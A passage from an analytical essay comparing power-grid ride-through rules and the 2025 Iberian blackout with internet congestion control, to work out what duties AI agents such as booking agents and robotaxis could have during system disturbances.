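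Texas comes closest to a test of a mandate, because ERCOT sets its own binding limits, including separate ones for older plants. *Recent Generator Ride-Through Events* (Moore and Valles, 2026) describes a fault on 30 June 2026 after which seven plants cut their output by a total of 401 MW. Most of them reduced their output or recovered slowly, without tripping. Three solar plants account for 266 MW, and ERCOT is still investigating whether part of their reduction was a response to an instruction to reduce output that arrived just after the fault. Two of the seven plants had failed in earlier faults, and their repairs were still under way.

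The loss was much smaller than those near Odessa in 2021 and 2022, which is consistent with progress, but this is weak evidence because faults differ in place and severity. Also, on 4 July, after four faults on a line near Odessa, batteries overreacted to swings in frequency. Limits on disconnecting do not address that problem.

NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability* report does not settle the question either. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC has completed most of its plan for inverter-based plants but is still working on ride-through and modeling. NERC's progress on the plan doesn't show how many plants now stay connected. Utility Dive says the report includes a loss of 1,800 MW of data center load in February 2025, before any grid had a detailed ride-through rule for data centers.

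### When staying connected is not enough

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Bialek (2026) estimates in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that 55 million people were affected, and describes the blackout as the first major one caused by high voltage. Ride-through rules had mostly focused on low voltage.

A power plant can lower the voltage nearby by absorbing reactive power. Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed some, but in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, regardless of the voltage. When one of these plants disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose at its neighbors. The lines also carried less power after each disconnection, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further.

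Operators had spent the previous half hour damping grid oscillations. They reconnected ten lines and switched off some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power), and both steps raised the voltage. The first large loss was 355 MW in Granada at 12:32:57, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW tripped in Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 MW tripped in five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. This was a much larger protective cascade than the second wave of disconnections in Virginia.

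Digital Substation, summarizing the panel's full report, reports at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements. If those plants had stayed connected, they would have kept the voltage from rising further but would not have brought it down.

Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Under the American standard PRC-029-1, a plant may disconnect after one second above 1.10 per unit, or 440 kilovolts on such a grid. So even a rule that strict would have given operators very little time once the voltage passed 440 kilovolts.

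The grid lacked control of the voltage itself. The conventional plants that were supposed to provide it were not required to respond at any particular speed, and some did not meet the requirements they had. Operators had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity by 12:32 and could not switch on the rest by hand in time. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the solar and wind plants could have controlled voltage but were not required to. Spain's grid operator had noticed this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

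Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, cite the panel's conclusion that only automatic control could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds, and simulate how quickly such control has to act. Across 108 disturbances on four model grids, plants tripped 1,363 times without fast corrective action and never with it, provided that their relays waited at least 160 milliseconds before tripping. When relays waited no longer than the 20 milliseconds that the fastest control needed to respond, some plants tripped whatever corrective action was taken.

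These results cover only the two seconds after each disturbance and assume relays that reset as soon as the voltage falls below their threshold. But they show that a minimum time for staying connected is useful because it gives controls time to act. The booking service's two-minute limit, for example, is useful only because backup computers can take over within that time. Without them, agents would just wait longer for a service that wasn't coming back.

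EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) treats the disconnections as a symptom of a wider failure to control voltage. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many Spanish power plants, paid for the review and have an interest in this explanation. The expert panel agreed that voltage control had failed but also criticized the plants' protection settings. According to pv magazine, the panel recommended both active voltage control and stronger requirements to ride through high voltage, particularly for small generators.

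The grid's last defense, automatic relays that disconnected customers as the frequency fell, did not help. Disconnecting customers is the right response to a shortage of power, but it tends to raise the voltage, and high voltage was bringing the system down. An operator who writes only one emergency response for agents faces the same danger if there is more than one kind of disturbance.

### Seven features of the grid

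Ride-through rules are practical on the grid partly because the grid has seven features that other shared systems may lack. The table gives rough judgments of how four kinds of system rate on each feature. In an open network, agents from many owners find and hire one another, and no company runs the whole network.

| Feature of the grid | Roads | Markets | Online services | Open networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
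| A common physical signal | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| A responsible system operator | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known physics | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| A small set of actions | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Slow design change | Partly | No | No | No |
| Identifiable owners | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Few adversaries | Yes | No | No | No |

Robotaxi owners hold licenses, and a car can do little besides drive on, pull over or stop. But unlike an inverter, which can sense the frequency of a whole grid, a car at one intersection where the traffic lights are out cannot sense the state of the whole city. Responsibility is also divided. In San Francisco, the city ran the traffic lights, Waymo ran the cars, and two state agencies regulated them.

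A market has an operator, the exchange, and every trader can see the price. But price is a poorer signal than frequency because nobody knows its correct value. A European grid should run at 50 hertz, whereas a sudden fall in a share price may be a disturbance or a response to real bad news. Exchanges therefore compare the price with its recent average. Some traders also profit when others panic, so a market has adversaries even on an ordinary day.

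An online service is in some ways easier to manage than a grid. Its owner can measure the success rate directly, publish it and refuse access to anyone who breaks the rules. Queueing theory predicts much of what happens when demand exceeds capacity, but not what a language model will do after an error. The owner can usually tell which account sent a request, but an agent browsing the public website may look like any other visitor.

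Open networks have none of the seven features. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts. Besides the divided responsibility for each agent, the experts warn that agents may behave differently in a chain than they do alone, and that there may be too many interacting parts for a human analyst to follow. These are opinions, not measurements, but they describe a system that has no one to write a ride-through rule and no specific party to obey it.

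Grid designs change slowly, so a standard can rely on tests for years, but a bad setting can also last for years. A company can correct a bad setting in its agents in an afternoon, and can reintroduce it just as quickly, as the firmware update did in 2024.

### The cases for and against transfer

The case for applying lessons from the grid to AI agents rests far more on how the grid's failures came about than on physics. Software largely determines when both inverters and AI agents withdraw, many copies of each share the same settings, and most of the harm falls on others.

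Power plants also respond together to signals unrelated to the grid's physical state, such as prices. Enlit World reports that the Iberian panel warned about solar plants that cut their output rapidly when electricity prices turn negative, because this abruptly changes the flow of power. Agents that follow a published price or status report could also react all at once. Better measurements of voltage in Spain or of a booking service's success rate would not prevent such reactions.

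The most serious argument against applying the grid's rule to agents is that their disturbances can last much longer. A grid fault usually lasts only about a tenth of a second, so staying connected is almost no burden on a healthy plant. The blackout that stopped Waymo's cars lasted for hours, and online services can be down for just as long. An agent that must wait through such a disturbance may make its customer miss a train. A duty to stay therefore has to be weaker for agents and let them leave earlier, so it will prevent fewer cascades.

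Another difficulty is that adversaries, unlike short circuits, can exploit the rules. A criminal who knows that agents must stay while the success rate is above 50% can keep a fraudulent service just above that level. The draft's separate grounds for stopping payments reduce this danger.

Darius and colleagues argue more generally that systemic risks depend on the domain, and that other systems may not collapse the way a financial system does. If so, the grid's numbers are useless for agents, and even its list of failures may be incomplete.

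These objections are strong against a single rule for all agents or any rule for open networks, but weaker against a rule for one service that has an operator, a measured success rate and known customers. The operator of such a service can use the form of PRC-029-1 and work out its own numbers.

### How the internet learned to slow down

The internet offers a different model, in which participants respond to trouble by reducing their demand. In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. It was the first of several such collapses.

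Computers send data over the internet in small packets and wait for the receiver to acknowledge them. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender sends the packet again. As queues grew in 1986, acknowledgements took longer, so senders resent packets that were still on their way and filled the network with duplicates. Alvaro and colleagues later simulated the same problem on a single server.

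Van Jacobson and Michael Karels published a solution in 1988. A sender should treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slow down, without waiting for anyone to tell it to. They also improved the timers and made new connections start with very few packets. The central rule, which engineers call additive increase and multiplicative decrease, has two parts:

- After each round trip without a loss, the sender allows itself one more packet in transit.
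- After a loss, it cuts the number roughly in half.

The sharp decrease lets queues drain, and the slow increase tests for spare capacity without immediately filling it. The rule also makes shares more equal. Suppose two senders have 80 and 20 packets in transit on a route with room for 100. After a loss they halve to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet at a time until the route is full again, at 65 and 35. After the next loss and recovery they have 57.5 and 42.5. The gap has shrunk from 60 to 30 to 15, although neither sender has any information about the other.

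No law required any of this. The solution spread because it came with a widely copied version of the Unix operating system from Berkeley, so most computers followed the rule by default. In 1989 the internet's standards body made it a requirement, though it cannot fine anyone. A user who wanted to cheat would have had to rewrite part of the operating system for a small gain. In solar inverters, however, copied defaults spread a harmful setting.

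Some programs got around the rule. Web browsers opened several connections at once, each of which received its own share, and some video and voice programs did not slow down at all. AI agents could get around such a rule even more easily, because anyone can write "keep trying until you succeed" in an agent's instructions. A user who does so may get the last seat on a train. Good defaults in the main agent frameworks would probably reach most agents, but a popular service would still need its own limits.

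The draft clauses for the booking service also reduce requests under stress and restore them slowly, but they use capacity differently. Suppose capacity falls to 600 requests a minute. If every agent halved its rate as soon as requests began to fail and then added 10% of normal each minute, demand would swing between about 300 and 600 and average 450. Few requests would fail, but a quarter of the capacity would go unused. The draft cap keeps all 600 in use, but about 175 requests fail each minute.

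The draft cap makes better use of the service, but someone must publish a success rate for it to work. Congestion control relies only on the failures each sender observes, so it could work on an open network with no operator. However, it does not address unfinished work. A sender that stops transmitting frees the route for others, but an agent that stops may leave a seat on hold or a car in a traffic lane.

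### Supplying a system or loading it

A solar plant must hold steady during a disturbance and an internet sender must slow down, because the plant supplies what the grid needs and the sender uses what the network is short of. The same test gives different duties to different agents:

| What the agent does | Example | Duty under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the system | A market maker that offers prices | Keep supplying, within limits |
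| Loads the system | A booking agent that sends requests | Send fewer requests, but finish or release what it has started |
| Occupies part of it | A robotaxi stopped in a lane | Clear the space |

Data centers are an apparent exception to this pattern because they draw power from the grid but still have to stay connected. If they disconnect after a brief fault, the grid is left with too much power. In a real shortage, however, operators want consumption to fall and will disconnect customers if necessary. The right duty therefore depends on what the system is short of at that moment, as well as on the agent's role.

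A booking service has no equivalent of surplus power. If half its customers leave, its computers stand idle and nothing breaks. The draft's minimum request rate therefore matters less than its requirement to pay for or release held seats. The minimum rate would matter more at a service that shuts down unused computers and takes a long time to restart them.

Some agents have more than one role. A translation agent on an open network supplies other agents and is itself a load on its model provider. If the provider is overloaded, the agent should send it fewer requests, but then it can supply less. A rule for such an agent would have to set a separate duty for each connection. The agent would also need to warn its customers before it slows down, so that they don't mistake the delay for a failure and retry.
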